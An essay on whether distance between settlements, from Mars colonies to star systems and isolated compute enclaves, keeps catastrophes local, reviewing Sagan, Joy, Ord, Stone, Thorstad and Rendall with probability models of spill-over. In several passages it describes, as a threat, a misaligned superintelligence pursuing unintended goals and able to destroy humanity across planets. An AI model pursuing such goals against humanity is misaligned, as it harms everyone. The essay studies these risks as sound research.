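# Whether distance between settlements can keep global catastrophes local

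## The argument that distance confines disasters

People who worry about human extinction often propose spreading out as a partial remedy. Apart from a few astronauts, everyone lives on one planet, under one atmosphere and within range of the same missiles. A reckless government, company or laboratory could in principle kill all of them, including those who saw the danger and would have stopped it. If humanity, or the AI systems that may succeed it, lived in many places far enough apart, the same recklessness would destroy only the group responsible, and more cautious groups would survive.

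In this argument, a settlement is a human or artificial community with its own location and government, such as a Mars colony or another star system. A catastrophe is local if it destroys only the settlement where it starts, and global if it destroys every settlement. These are the ends of a range, since a real disaster might destroy three settlements out of ten. The most important number is the spill-over probability, q, which is the chance that a catastrophe that starts in one settlement becomes global. While everyone lives on one planet, q is high for the worst hazards. Proponents hope that distance brings it close to zero.

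### Someone survives, or the prudent inherit

The argument has a weaker and a stronger form, and people can easily accept the stronger one on evidence that supports only the weaker.

The weaker claim is that someone, somewhere, will survive a disaster. Counterbalance's *Human Dispersion* predicts that people will have spread beyond Earth within a century or two and calls this "a potent hedge against self-inflicted catastrophe". Nick D and Rob S (2019), in *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*, treat Earth as a single point of failure and colonies as lifeboats, in which a few thousand people could keep knowledge and technology going until they could rebuild. Neither argument depends on who the survivors are, so even a careless colony would serve if it were out of range.

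The weaker claim does not always depend on outer space, either. Nick D and Rob S initially disagreed, one favoring off-world colonies and the other sealed shelters on Earth. They eventually agreed that the shelters give very similar protection for much less money and should come first.

The stronger claim is that cautious settlements will make up a growing share of the survivors. In an invented example, five of ten settlements are cautious, each with a 1 percent chance per century of destroying itself, and five are reckless, each with a 20 percent chance. If every catastrophe stays local and nobody founds new settlements, an average of about 4.5 cautious settlements and 0.5 reckless ones remain after a thousand years. The cautious share has risen from a half to roughly nine-tenths, and the average risk per settlement has fallen from 10.5 percent per century to about 3 percent, even though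 no settlement has become more careful.

That is selection for prudence, a rise in the share of cautious settlements because reckless ones destroy themselves. It is attractive because it seems to lead towards existential security, a lasting state in which the chance of losing humanity's whole future stays very low. The weaker claim implies no such trend, because settlements that survived only by being out of range are as likely to destroy themselves as the lost ones were.

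### From Goddard to Joy

The idea is older than spaceflight. Robert Goddard, the American rocket pioneer, thought that people would have to navigate interplanetary space "to ensure the continuance of the race". His Russian counterpart, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, wrote of moving to a younger star once the Sun had exhausted its energy, a natural danger that people could not prevent by behaving better on Earth. Sagan (1994) quotes both men as forerunners in *Pale Blue Dot*.

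Much of the political side of the argument comes from Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist known for his designs for orbiting habitats. In an interview with Omni, he described colonies of a few thousand to perhaps fifty thousand people, governed as simply as a New England town with its town meeting. They would live on solar power and their own crops, so they would have no reason to join a larger state. He also saw a defensive advantage in the fact that they could be placed far apart.

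Louis Halle's 1980 article in *Foreign Affairs*, "A Hopeful Future for Mankind", presented the colonization of space as a way to keep humanity safe if nuclear war came. Halle had served on the US State Department's Policy Planning Staff and then taught international studies in Geneva. Goddard and Tsiolkovsky had connected space travel with human survival decades earlier, though Halle's article is sometimes credited with doing so first. In the terms above, Halle makes the weaker claim, that people living elsewhere would survive a war that ruined Earth.

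The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the case its fullest popular statement. He began by observing that humans gained the power to wipe themselves out and the power to leave the planet within the same few centuries, and from the same technology. He set this coincidence against a calculation by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who had used only the age of the species to estimate that humans will probably last between 12 and 8 million more years. Sagan found "a strange, vaporish quality" in the reasoning. He replied that the coincidence makes the present exceptional, so the bad outcomes are worse and the good ones better than Gott's method allows.

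Sagan's remedy was self-sufficient communities on many worlds. If people on one world damaged its ozone layer, those on the others could take it as a warning. If a comet struck one world, it would probably leave the rest untouched. He estimated that the spacefaring nations could make a start, with people on near-Earth asteroids and bases on Mars, by less than doubling their space budgets. Huang, in *Sagan's rationale for human spaceflight*, highlights Sagan's phrase "spaceflight or extinction", which sums up the case.

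Most of this is again the weaker claim. Sagan comes close to the stronger one in a passage about civilizations on other planets. He supposed that some of them limit what anyone may do with dangerous knowledge and survive, while others, less lucky or less prudent, perish. With only a handful of settlements, luck could easily decide which ones survive. Sagan was also describing civilizations that had arisen separately, light-years apart. Human colonies would have common ancestors, trade with one another and run one another's software, so it is hard to infer much about them from his case.

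Critics objected early on that settlers would bring their faults with them. During the 1970s debate over space colonies, one contributor argued, in a reply posted online by the National Space Society, that "you cannot escape character" and that the worst traits of the existing society would survive the move. The contributor added that people with the mentality behind the arms race are the ones who most want the seemingly infinite energy and materials of space. If that is right, settlers would be more likely to have that mentality than the people who stay behind.

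The best-known form of the objection came from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, in an essay for Wired (2000). Joy wrote about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, whose products might copy themselves. People can also freely copy the knowledge behind these technologies, unlike plutonium. He cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30 percent risk of human extinction and noted that some serious people already wanted to leave Earth as fast as possible. He asked who would take responsibility for everyone left behind, and whether it was not likely that we would "take our problems with us or find, later, that they have followed us".

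Joy's question combines two ways the argument could fail. In the first, the settlers take their problems with them. Every colony then has the same dangerous knowledge and bad habits, and each may destroy itself without anything passing between them. This is one source of correlated risk, meaning a risk that is more likely to strike other settlements if it strikes one. The philosopher Toby Ord has since made such risks the centre of his own doubts about safety through space settlement. In the second, the problems follow the settlers. Something physically crosses the gap, so q was never low. Demis Hassabis, the founder of the AI company DeepMind, reportedly made this second reply to Elon Musk about AI and Mars. A wider gap helps against problems that follow the settlers but does very little against those they bring with them.

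Joy posed his point as a question and gave little direct argument for it, so it challenges the optimists but is hardly evidence against them. He proposed relinquishment, a deliberate limit on developing the most dangerous technologies and on pursuing the knowledge behind them, and took the American abandonment of biological weapons as his model. Six years earlier, Sagan had considered a broader retreat from technology and judged it unstable because someone would eventually see an advantage in abandoning it.

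### What the stronger claim needs

The argument assumes that disasters stay where they start. This holds for Sagan's examples, an impact and a damaged ozone layer, because neither can reach another planet. The assumption is less secure for disasters that involve an intention. Sagan remarked that the settlers would have the advantage in any serious quarrel with Earth, and he listed the technology for deflecting asteroids among the new dangers. According to many writers, three hazards would cross any distance. The first is a self-replicating machine, which builds copies of itself from local materials; the spacefaring kind is called a von Neumann probe. The second is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy all matter it met. The third is a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans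 that pursues goals its makers did not intend. If those writers are right, q is close to one for these hazards however the settlements are arranged.

The settlements that escape must also be able to survive and repair themselves indefinitely without outside supplies. O'Neill's sunlight and crops would meet part of that need. But a Mars colony that imports its medicines and microchips would die out a few years after a catastrophe on Earth cut off those imports.

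The weaker claim requires only this, and only of one settlement. Selection for prudence also requires settlements to differ in caution and pass those differences on. Sagan expected large differences between settlements. He thought each society would be proud of its own world and customs and would exaggerate what set it apart. But his guess about caution fits poorly with the stronger claim, because it implies that the first colonies would be less careful than Earth. He imagined the off-Earth settlements as adventurous and open to new technology, while Earth might have to prize caution and fear new knowledge.

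A separate worry is that settlements may not pass on their caution. If a settlement's attitude to risk swings back and forth every few generations but disasters come once in several centuries, a catastrophe removes whoever happened to be reckless at the time, and the survivors' grandchildren may be no more careful. Nick D and Rob S also value variety, but in the design of shelters, so that no single flaw can make them all fail. That supports the weaker claim but doesn't make anyone more prudent.

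The outcome also depends on who resettles the emptied places. In the example above, nobody founded new settlements. Suppose instead that the reckless lose a fifth of their settlements each century and then found one new settlement for every four that remain. Their numbers hold steady (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), while cautious settlements that stay at home dwindle by 1 percent a century, so selection now favours the reckless. The critic who expected people with an arms-race mentality to be the keenest on space was in effect predicting this. This condition seems to me the least discussed in the early writing.

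Selection for prudence takes time, and it works only if no global catastrophe comes first. But it works through local catastrophes, each of which could become global. If q, the chance that a local disaster becomes global, is 10 percent, and all five reckless settlements eventually destroy themselves, the chance that none of the five disasters becomes global is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. With q at 1 percent, that chance is 95 percent. With fifty reckless settlements and q still at 1 percent, it is about 61 percent. So having more settlements makes the selection more reliable, but also requires a smaller q.

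### Three settings

Writers apply the argument to settlements within one solar system, settlements around different stars, and compute enclaves. A compute enclave is computing hardware, along with the AI systems or digital minds running on it, that is cut off from other enclaves. The time a signal takes to travel between places differs enormously across these settings. No known influence travels faster than light, so a disaster could not arrive sooner than a signal travelling at that speed. The delays below follow from the distances and the speed of light, which is about a third lower in optical fibre than in empty space.

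| Between | Distance | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|
| Two data centres in one region | 1,000 km of fibre | 5 milliseconds |
| Data centres on opposite sides of Earth | 20,000 km of fibre | 100 milliseconds |
| Earth and the Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds |
| Earth and Mars | 55 to 400 million km | 3 to 22 minutes |
| Earth and Neptune | about 4.5 billion km | about 4 hours |
| The Sun and the nearest other star | 4.2 light-years | 4.2 years |

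Signals take minutes to hours to travel between planets in the solar system. That delay disrupts conversation, but malicious software or a weapon design is just as dangerous if it arrives twenty minutes late. Physical travel is much slower. Nick D and Rob S put the trip to Mars at six months or more, which would give most infections time to become apparent on board. Distance therefore protects Mars better against a plague than against a computer virus. The planets also share a star, and Sagan warned that in the long run solar outbursts, comet showers or a nearby supernova could threaten many of them at once.

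A signal takes years to travel between stars, and a ship at 1 percent of the speed of light would need more than four centuries to reach the star nearest the Sun. Any disaster that spreads slower than light gives some warning, provided that somebody is watching and news of it arrives first. These delays also rule out timely help and make supervision nearly impossible, because an inspector's report from the nearest star would be four years old on arrival.

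The gaps between settlements may not stay this wide. Sagan pointed out that the Oort Cloud, the shell of comets around the Sun, perhaps reaches halfway to the nearest star, and that its trillion or so comets lie about as far from one another as Mars does from Earth. Communities could live on them. A population spread across these comets would span light-years, but each settlement would have neighbours only minutes away by radio, and a disaster able to cross one small gap might cross them all in turn. The distance to the nearest neighbour therefore matters much more for confining a disaster than the width of the whole population. Sagan imagined that some communities, "wary of contamination", would cut their ties and try to disappear.

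A compute enclave on Earth is separate only while its operators keep it disconnected, because a signal delay of a tenth of a second is no barrier. They can disconnect it in an afternoon, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a Mars colony. They can also reconnect it in an afternoon, by mistake or because isolation has become inconvenient, whereas nobody can remove the distance to Mars. And disconnection protects enclaves only from threats that travel over the network. They still share the planet's atmosphere and its wars, and usually its power grids and chip factories.

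## Probability models of spreading out

Several writers have tried to calculate how much safer a civilization becomes by spreading out. Their models show how much safety it gains if disasters stay local, and how little spill-over between settlements it takes to cancel that gain. They can't show that disasters do stay local, because they take the probability of spill-over as given.

### Independent failures

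The simplest model has n settlements, each with a chance a of destroying itself in any given century. The failures are independent, meaning that a disaster in one settlement doesn't change the chance of a disaster in another. Survivors resettle the empty places before the next century begins. Humanity then dies out only if every settlement fails in the same century, which has a chance of a^n. If a is 10 percent, the chance of extinction each century is 10 percent with one settlement, 1 percent with two, and one in a million with six.

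Even with a one-in-a-million risk per century, six settlements would eventually all be destroyed in the same century, after a million centuries on average. To survive forever, humanity would have to keep adding settlements. Toby Ord has pointed out that the number need only grow logarithmically, which means by a fixed amount every time the elapsed time becomes ten times longer.

The proof is in Sandberg and Armstrong's *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (2012), which covers any entity that copies itself into different places. If N(t) is the number of settlements in century t, the chance of surviving forever is the product of 1 − a^N(t) over all centuries. That product is above zero if and only if the risks a^N(t) add up to a finite total.

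Suppose a is 10 percent, and humanity starts with one settlement and adds two for every tenfold increase in elapsed time. It has three settlements in the tenth century, five in the hundredth and thirteen in the millionth. If the number rises smoothly in between, allowing fractions of a settlement, the risk of extinction in century t is 0.1/t². The risks run 10 percent, 2.5 percent, 1.1 percent and so on. Their sum is finite, and the chance of surviving forever is about 84 percent. If humanity adds only one settlement per tenfold increase, the risk in century t is 0.1/t. Those risks add up to infinity, though very slowly, so extinction is eventually certain. Whether logarithmic growth gives humanity a chance of surviving forever therefore depends on its rate.

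Replacing lost settlements is a more serious problem than finding places for new ones. Sandberg and Armstrong note that, even limited by the speed of light, the number of copies could grow as the cube of time, at least until the expansion of the universe puts the remaining material out of reach. But they assume that copying takes much less time than the typical interval between losses, which is reasonable for computer files but doubtful for a Mars colony. If one of two settlements is lost and rebuilding it takes three centuries, the other has a 27 percent chance of failing before the work is done.

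Having many settlements is also only one way to survive. *Survival Strategies* (2008) contrasts "being many", the method of natural selection, with "being smart", the method open to a single civilization. In the model above, being smart means lowering a instead of raising n. Ord describes the requirement as cutting the risk by some constant fraction every century. That would suffice, but so would a slower decline. A risk of 0.1/t², for example, falls by an ever smaller fraction each century and still has a finite sum. A single planet with that risk would have the same 84 percent chance of surviving as the growing chain of settlements.

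### Shared causes

In The Precipice (2020), Ord accepted that adding settlements would make losing all of them less likely if their risks were independent, but he disputed that the risks are independent. He listed disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values as partly correlated risks. He called misaligned AI and vacuum collapse almost completely correlated, and presumed that some undiscovered dangers would be correlated too. He concluded that settling space helps, because it removes the uncorrelated risks, but is "by no means sufficient".

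Even a small correlation between failures can greatly raise the risk of losing every settlement. Suppose that in 99 centuries out of 100 each settlement has a 9.2 percent chance of failing, but that in the remaining one some shared cause, such as a popular and ruinous ideology, raises the chance to 90 percent everywhere. Each settlement's average risk is still 10 percent per century. But six settlements now have about a 0.5 percent chance per century of all failing together, roughly five thousand times the one-in-a-million chance they would have if they failed independently. It would take 88 settlements to bring the risk back down to one in a million.

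Eighty-eight is still a possible number, so Ord overstated the case when he wrote that the argument applies only to statistically independent risks. Sandberg and Armstrong reach a similar result for a case in which a fraction r of the copies always share one fate and the rest are independent. The linked copies count as a single copy, so the risk is a^(1 + (1 − r)n). If nine-tenths of fifty settlements are linked, the fifty give as much protection as six independent ones. The required number still grows only logarithmically.

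Adding settlements does not reduce a risk that is completely correlated across them. If the shared cause in the ideology example were certain to destroy every settlement, the risk would be 1 percent per century whether there were six settlements or six million. Sandberg and Armstrong expect that, in practice, dangers of this kind will outweigh the chance of many separate accidents. They write that making more copies has no further advantage beyond a certain point.

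### When another settlement adds danger

The ruinous ideology in the example above strikes at the same rate however many settlements there are. Vacuum decay or a misaligned AI might instead begin in any settlement, so each new one adds a place where a catastrophe that destroys them all could start. Ord modelled this in a 2025 comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), an essay by the doctoral student Jordan Stone.

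In Ord's model, each settlement has a chance a per century of destroying itself and a chance b per century of destroying all the settlements. Survivors restore the lost settlements. With n settlements, the risk of losing them all in a century is about a^n + nb. Each extra settlement reduces a^n and increases nb. Ord set a at 10 percent and b at one in a million.

| Settlements | All fail separately | One destroys all | Total risk per century |
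|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 in a million | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2 in a million | 1% |
| 4 | 100 in a million | 4 in a million | 104 in a million |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 6 in a million | 7 in a million |
| 7 | 0.1 in a million | 7 in a million | 7.1 in a million |
| 100 | negligible | 100 in a million | 100 in a million |
| 1 million | negligible | 63% | 63% |

The risk is lowest with six settlements and almost as low with seven. At about 105,000 settlements, it is back at the 10 percent of a single planet. With a million, the exact chance that at least one settlement destroys everything is 1 − (1 − b)^n, or 63 percent. The approximation nb would give 100 percent because it counts a century with two such disasters twice.

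These inputs favor the optimists. A settlement starts a local or global catastrophe with probability a + b. The spill-over probability q is the share of those catastrophes that become global, b/(a + b), which is about 1 in 100,000 with Ord's numbers. Nobody has measured q for any serious hazard, so other values are worth testing.

Adding a settlement to n existing ones lowers the total risk if a^n × (1 − a) is larger than b. With a fixed at 10 percent, a second settlement lowers the risk if b is below 9 percent, and a third does if b is below 0.9 percent.

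| Chance b of destroying all | Spill-over probability q | Best number of settlements | Risk per century at that number | Number at which risk returns to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 2 | 3% | about 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 3 | 0.4% | about 105 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 6 | 7 in a million | about 105,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 9 | 10 in a billion | about 105 million |

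If b is above roughly 9 percent, even a second settlement increases the risk. Below that, the best number of settlements changes very little. A thousandfold fall in b adds only three, while the lowest achievable risk falls several hundredfold. In every row that lowest risk is a small multiple of b, and adding more settlements cannot reduce it further. Making the settlements more fragile changes these results less than one might expect. With a at 50 percent and b at one in a million, the best number is nineteen and the risk is 21 in a million. A civilization that already has a few settlements therefore has to get almost all further safety from lowering b.

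Ord called the model overly simple and its parameters arbitrary. It leaves out disasters that would destroy, say, three settlements out of ten, and it gives every settlement the same b, although a small mining outpost and an industrial planet would hardly be equally dangerous. He worried most about much larger numbers of settlements. If humanity settled 100 billion star systems, it would face as much of this risk every century as a single system would in 100 billion centuries. He thought that reducing the risk to 1 percent per century within a few centuries might not be very hard. Keeping the risk for a whole galaxy at 1 percent would require a chance of about one in ten trillion per system, and he was much less sure that anyone could achieve that. He wrote that in the worst case, the added danger could outweigh everything gained by settling other stars. His proposed remedies rely mainly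 on settlements that lack the means to endanger the rest.

### Near certainty over many systems and ages

Stone extends the multiplication over time. Suppose each of N star systems has a chance p per century of setting off something that would destroy a civilization of any size, such as vacuum decay or a swarm of self-replicating machines. The chance that this has happened within T centuries is 1 − (1 − p)^(N×T). If p is one in a trillion and N is 100 million, the risk for the whole galaxy is one in 10,000 per century, but 63 percent over a million years and above 99.99 percent over ten million. Stone concludes that the probability is "effectively 100%" and that motives hardly matter, though the most likely one would be a wish to end suffering on a vast scale.

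The formula is correct only if p stays constant. If the galaxy's risk started at one in 10,000 per century and halved every thousand years, the total over all future time would be about 0.15 percent. Slower declines can also keep the total finite. While settled space expands at a steady speed, N grows as the cube of time, so p would have to fall faster than 1/t⁴. Once the galaxy is full, p only has to fall faster than 1/t. Such a fall could happen if reckless settlements destroy themselves in local disasters, but p could also rise. Stone expects destructive technology to outgrow every defence eventually, and nobody has data on either trend.

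Multiplying by N also assumes that each system's risk is independent of the others'. Correlated risks make settlements less useful as backups, but they lower the chance that at least one system triggers the disaster. Suppose all 100 million systems use the same safeguards, and these hold everywhere or fail everywhere. That chance is then one in a trillion per century instead of one in 10,000. Ord similarly argued that doubling the number of people in a well-governed system need not double its danger, because the government restrains its most irresponsible citizens, whereas doubling the number of independent governments might. Stone's conclusion is explicitly about a galaxy without effective common government, and it is strongest if light-years of separation make such government impossible.

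The hazards must also exist. Physics allows someone to trigger vacuum decay either in every system or in none, so adding more systems or more time doesn't make it more likely to be possible. Matthew Rendall applies this reasoning to superintelligent AI in the forum essay *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quoting the remark that for such a hypothesis "there is only one 'trial.'" Stone puts the chance that vacuum decay is possible at 50 percent. On that estimate, the cumulative risk from vacuum decay levels off at 50 percent, however many systems there are.

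Stone would reply that the list is long. The essay gives ten hazards, each with a guess at whether it is possible and whether it would end a galactic civilization. If the guesses are independent, they imply a 99.6 percent chance that at least one hazard is real and fatal. But the largest contributions come from self-replicating machines, superintelligence and hostile aliens, which all require attackers to beat defenders across interstellar space, so the guesses about them are likely to be right or wrong together. Without these three, the figure is 74 percent, and most of that comes from the even odds given to vacuum decay.

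Uncertainty about the annual rate also means that extinction becomes nearly certain more slowly. Rendall's example is the Stern Review, a British government report on climate economics, which assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction per year. At that rate humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested that the true rate is at least ten times lower. Someone who finds 0.1 and 0.01 percent equally credible should put the chance of lasting 10,000 years at about 18 percent, almost all of which comes from the lower rate. Over millions of years extinction still becomes nearly certain, unless one of the possible rates is zero or keeps falling. Rendall gives a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, which would reduce Stone's near certainty to at most 95 or 90 percent. Asked why the figure was not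 0.5 or 50 percent, Rendall called it a subjective judgement.

### Whether settlement ends the time of perils

According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, named after Sagan's phrase, existential risk will stay high for some centuries and then, if humanity survives, drop to a low level. Some defenders expect space settlement to cause the drop. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that settlement is unlikely to do so, and he kept the argument in a later version, *High risk, low reward*. He called the whole hypothesis "probably false" in the 2022 abstract, but wrote more cautiously in the later paper that it lacks good support.

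Thorstad modelled how much it is worth to reduce risk today and found that the value is large only if risk later falls both far and soon. With a constant 20 percent risk per century, humanity can expect only four more centuries. If the period of high risk lasts two centuries and the risk afterwards is 0.1 percent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, is worth about 16 centuries of human life. If the later risk is 0.01 percent, the same cut is worth about 160 centuries. But if the high risk lasts twenty centuries before falling to 0.1 percent, the cut is worth less than half a century, because humanity has only about a 1 percent chance of surviving that long.

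Thorstad doubted that settling other planets could lower existential risk enough. Settlements would protect humanity well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord, whose estimates Thorstad used, puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 for the coming century, out of a total risk of one in six. Removing them entirely would lower the total from 16.67 to 16.66 percent. Removing climate change as well, at one in a thousand, would leave 16.6 percent. Much of the rest comes from engineered pandemics and misaligned AI. Thorstad found it hard to believe that a machine able to control all life on Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists", or that terrorists able to infect everyone on Earth could not get their pathogen to Mars.

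He acknowledged that star systems light-years apart might have years to prepare for a spreading disaster, but said it would be millennia before people lived in many of them, and by then the perils would have lasted too long.

Ord's own estimates give an alarming result in his later model, but only on an extreme reading. If the natural and climate risks are the only local ones, a is about 0.1 percent and b about 16.6 percent, and a second settlement as dangerous as Earth would raise the total risk from 17 to 30 percent. Thorstad doesn't say that every engineered pandemic or hostile AI would reach every planet, and a small colony would be less likely than Earth to create one.

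Rendall (2024) directly opposed this view in *Space settlement and the time of perils*. He argued that many settlements would stay exposed to dangerous information, but that some settlers would have left Earth for religious or moral reasons, or expressly to preserve humanity, and would cut off contact. Only a minority would have to succeed for humanity to have a long future. A reader, titotal, replied that an AI able to wipe out humanity on Earth could probably do so throughout the solar system, because the other colonies would be more fragile and even Pluto is only about ten years' flight away. In terms of Ord's model, they disagree about b for colonies around one star, and both offer only plausible conjecture about it.

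Rendall's follow-up, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, distinguishes dangers that persist, such as nuclear war, from dangers of transition, which humanity either survives or doesn't. If superintelligence is a danger of transition, one of the two largest obstacles to Thorstad's drop in risk could disappear regardless of how far apart settlements are. Settlements would then mainly face wars and pandemics, against which distance protects better. Thorstad explicitly set aside the possibility that AI itself might end the time of perils.

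Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, thought it more than 50 percent likely that civilization would reach a robust state, according to a 2022 forum comment quoted in the reference entry *Duration of the time of perils*. Asked about the risk that would remain, he suggested about one in a million per century. Space colonization is one of his reasons, but he credits it only with robustness against "local disruption". He relies mostly on other reasons, including aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI and policies that stay stable for billions of years. So Shulman disagrees with Thorstad about the future level of risk, but hardly at all about what distance alone can do.

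Thorstad's latest answer is *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He wrote that the highest estimates of the future's value rely on versions of the hypothesis in which risk falls by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries and then stays low for a million or a billion years. He saw no obvious reason to give that combination a probability near 1 percent, or even near one in 100,000.

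In Ord's model, going from one planet to six lowers the risk from 10 percent to 7 in a million, a factor of about 14,000. Humanity would then have a 93 percent chance of lasting another million years, but practically no chance of lasting a billion. The full improvement depends on q, the share of catastrophes that spill over, being about 1 in 100,000. If q were 1 in 100, settlement could lower the risk by a factor of 25 at most.

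The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell objects that the hypothesis matters even if it is improbable, because even a 1 percent chance of an enormous future makes the expected stakes enormous. He also considers Thorstad far too confident about the limits of future technology. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) makes a similar argument from estimates of as many as 10^52 future people. Thorstad replies that anyone can invent any number of high-stakes scenarios, and that we need evidence for each before giving it even a 1 percent chance. The dispute is mostly about how much to spend on preventing extinction. A 1 percent chance that settlements would be safe might justify building them, even though they would very probably be unsafe.

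## Models of selection among separated settlements

Ord's model gives every settlement the same fixed chance of causing a disaster. Selection for prudence would lower the average chance over time, but only if local disasters remove reckless settlements before a disaster becomes global.

Nobody has data on this, so the arithmetic in the next two parts uses invented numbers. It illustrates how low the spill-over probability must be, and how small a growth advantage lets reckless settlements win anyway.

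### One chance of spill-over per reckless settlement

The earlier calculation for five reckless settlements works for any number. If k reckless settlements each end in one catastrophe and nobody replaces them, the chance that all k catastrophes stay local is (1 − q)^k.

| Reckless settlements (k) | q = 10% | q = 1% | q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 69 | 0.07% | 50% | 93% |
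| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.004% | 37% |

If the spill-over probability q is 1 percent, the other settlements have about a 90 percent chance of surviving when ten reckless settlements destroy themselves, and about a 50 percent chance when 69 do. To keep the chance at 90 percent, q must be no higher than about 1 in 950 for a hundred reckless settlements, and about 1 in 9.5 million for a million.

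Rarer catastrophes do not improve these odds. If catastrophes come a tenth as often, the reckless settlements take ten times as long to disappear, but they go through the same number of catastrophes before they do. The delay helps only if people use it to lower q or to reform some of the reckless settlements.

Stone multiplied the risk by the number of settlements and centuries, so the total kept rising. In the selection model, the total stops rising once the last reckless settlement has destroyed itself, provided that no reckless settlers replace the ones who died. If there are ten reckless settlements, each with a 10 percent chance of destroying itself per century, and equally reckless settlers refill every empty place, they cause one catastrophe per century on average. When each catastrophe has a 1 percent chance (q) of becoming global, the chance of avoiding a global one falls to 50 percent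 after 69 centuries and to about 1 in 22,000 after 1,000 centuries.

The formula applies q independently to each catastrophe. If the 1 percent instead represents uncertainty about whether some hazard can cross space at all, there is only one trial, as in Rendall's argument about AI, and the chance stays at 99 percent however many settlements there are.

### How quickly the reckless disappear

Suppose that reckless settlements fail at 10 percent per century and prudent ones at 1 percent. Each century 90 percent of the reckless and 99 percent of the prudent survive, so the ratio of reckless to prudent settlements shrinks by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.10. Starting from an even split, the reckless share reaches 10 percent when 1.10^t = 9, which takes about 23 centuries. Reaching 1 percent takes about 48 centuries. If both failure rates were ten times lower, the reckless share would take about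 243 centuries to reach 10 percent.

These figures assume that the two kinds found new settlements at the same rate. If they don't, the reckless share grows whenever the reckless growth factor per century is more than 1.10 times the prudent one. For example, if prudent settlements multiply by 1.05 each century, reckless ones need a factor of only 1.155. The required advantage is less than a tenth of a percent per year, and it shrinks as disasters become rarer. If both kinds were ten times safer, an advantage of 1.009 per century would be enough. If the number of reckless settlements keeps growing, so does k, and a global catastrophe will eventually happen unless q is zero or keeps falling.

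The outcome is better where space is full and neither kind of settlement has a growth advantage. Suppose there are a hundred settlements, half of them reckless, and survivors of both kinds refill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. The reckless share still falls to 10 percent in 23 centuries, but reckless settlements establish some new ones along the way, so they cause about 75 catastrophes instead of 50. If q is 1 percent, there is a 47 percent chance that none of the 75 becomes global.

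Even after that, the population is not secure. If a hundred prudent settlements each have a 1 percent chance of failing per century, together they cause about one catastrophe per century. With q at 1 percent, the chance of losing everything is then 1 percent per century, the same as for a single prudent planet.

Selection also acts only against carelessness that causes local catastrophes. A global catastrophe leaves no survivors, so it never raises the share of settlements that avoid causing one. If the same habits prevent both kinds of catastrophe, selection lowers the global risk too. But a settlement could have excellent reactors and well-guarded laboratories and still be careless about releasing self-replicating machines, and selection would do nothing to remove it. For a hazard with q close to one, there is almost no selection.

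### Why some writers expected peaceful survivors

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that aggressive civilizations do not last long after they invent apocalyptic weapons. They concluded that only the societies least inclined to conquer the galaxy would survive long enough to colonize much of it. They thought this peaceful disposition would have to extend to every state and every individual. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis wrote in 1984 that only civilizations that gave up material growth would survive, and that these survivors would fill the galaxy with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson quoted both passages as examples of astronomers relying on intuitive theories of society.

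These civilizations, like those in *Pale Blue Dot*, arose separately, and each faces its dangerous period before it can settle other stars. Human settlements would go through that period after spreading, while within reach of one another.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse* comes closer to a general theory. It starts from Hanson's idea of a Great Filter, a step that very few pass on the way from dead matter to a spacefaring civilization. An early filter, such as the origin of cells, makes civilizations rare without changing what they value, while a late filter changes the mix of values among those that get through, in a direction that depends on the filter. War with weapons of mass destruction favors peaceful civilizations. Dangerous research favors those that can coordinate and restrain their curiosity. A lack of interest in leaving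 home favors adventurous ones. Asteroids and supernovae favor no particular kind, because a civilization has hardly any influence over them.

Oesterheld describes selection for both prudence and expansion but doesn't estimate which is stronger. He calls all these claims speculative. He also warns that the traits behind peacefulness might include democracy, tolerance, a world government or global authoritarianism, so the prudent civilizations that survive a dangerous period could be ones few of us would choose as successors. Catastrophes that change a civilization's values without destroying it complicate matters further, because they give power to whatever values emerge afterward.

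### Hanson's frontier

Hanson's own model is about expansion. A colonizing craft, which he calls a seed, lands at an "oasis" such as a star, builds up a colony from the local resources, and launches more seeds. Let R be the resources that the colony has to spend when it launches, C the cost of one seed, and A the number of seeds that must leave for one to arrive. The number of seeds that arrive from each colony is then

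G = R / (C × A).

If each generation covers a distance x in a time T, the lineage advances at a speed x/T. Hanson shows that the colonists at the leading edge must be those who maximize x/T while keeping G, the average number of new colonies each colony founds, at 1 or more. If some colonists there had G = 10, they could send seeds farther or launch them sooner, and still have enough descendants to carry on even though fewer seeds would arrive. Anyone who did this would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. The process ends only when G has fallen to 1 and there is no surplus left to trade for speed.

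The losses at this edge could be enormous. Hanson calculates that a trillion plain seeds are worth about as much as a million seeds that are twice as good at surviving the journey.

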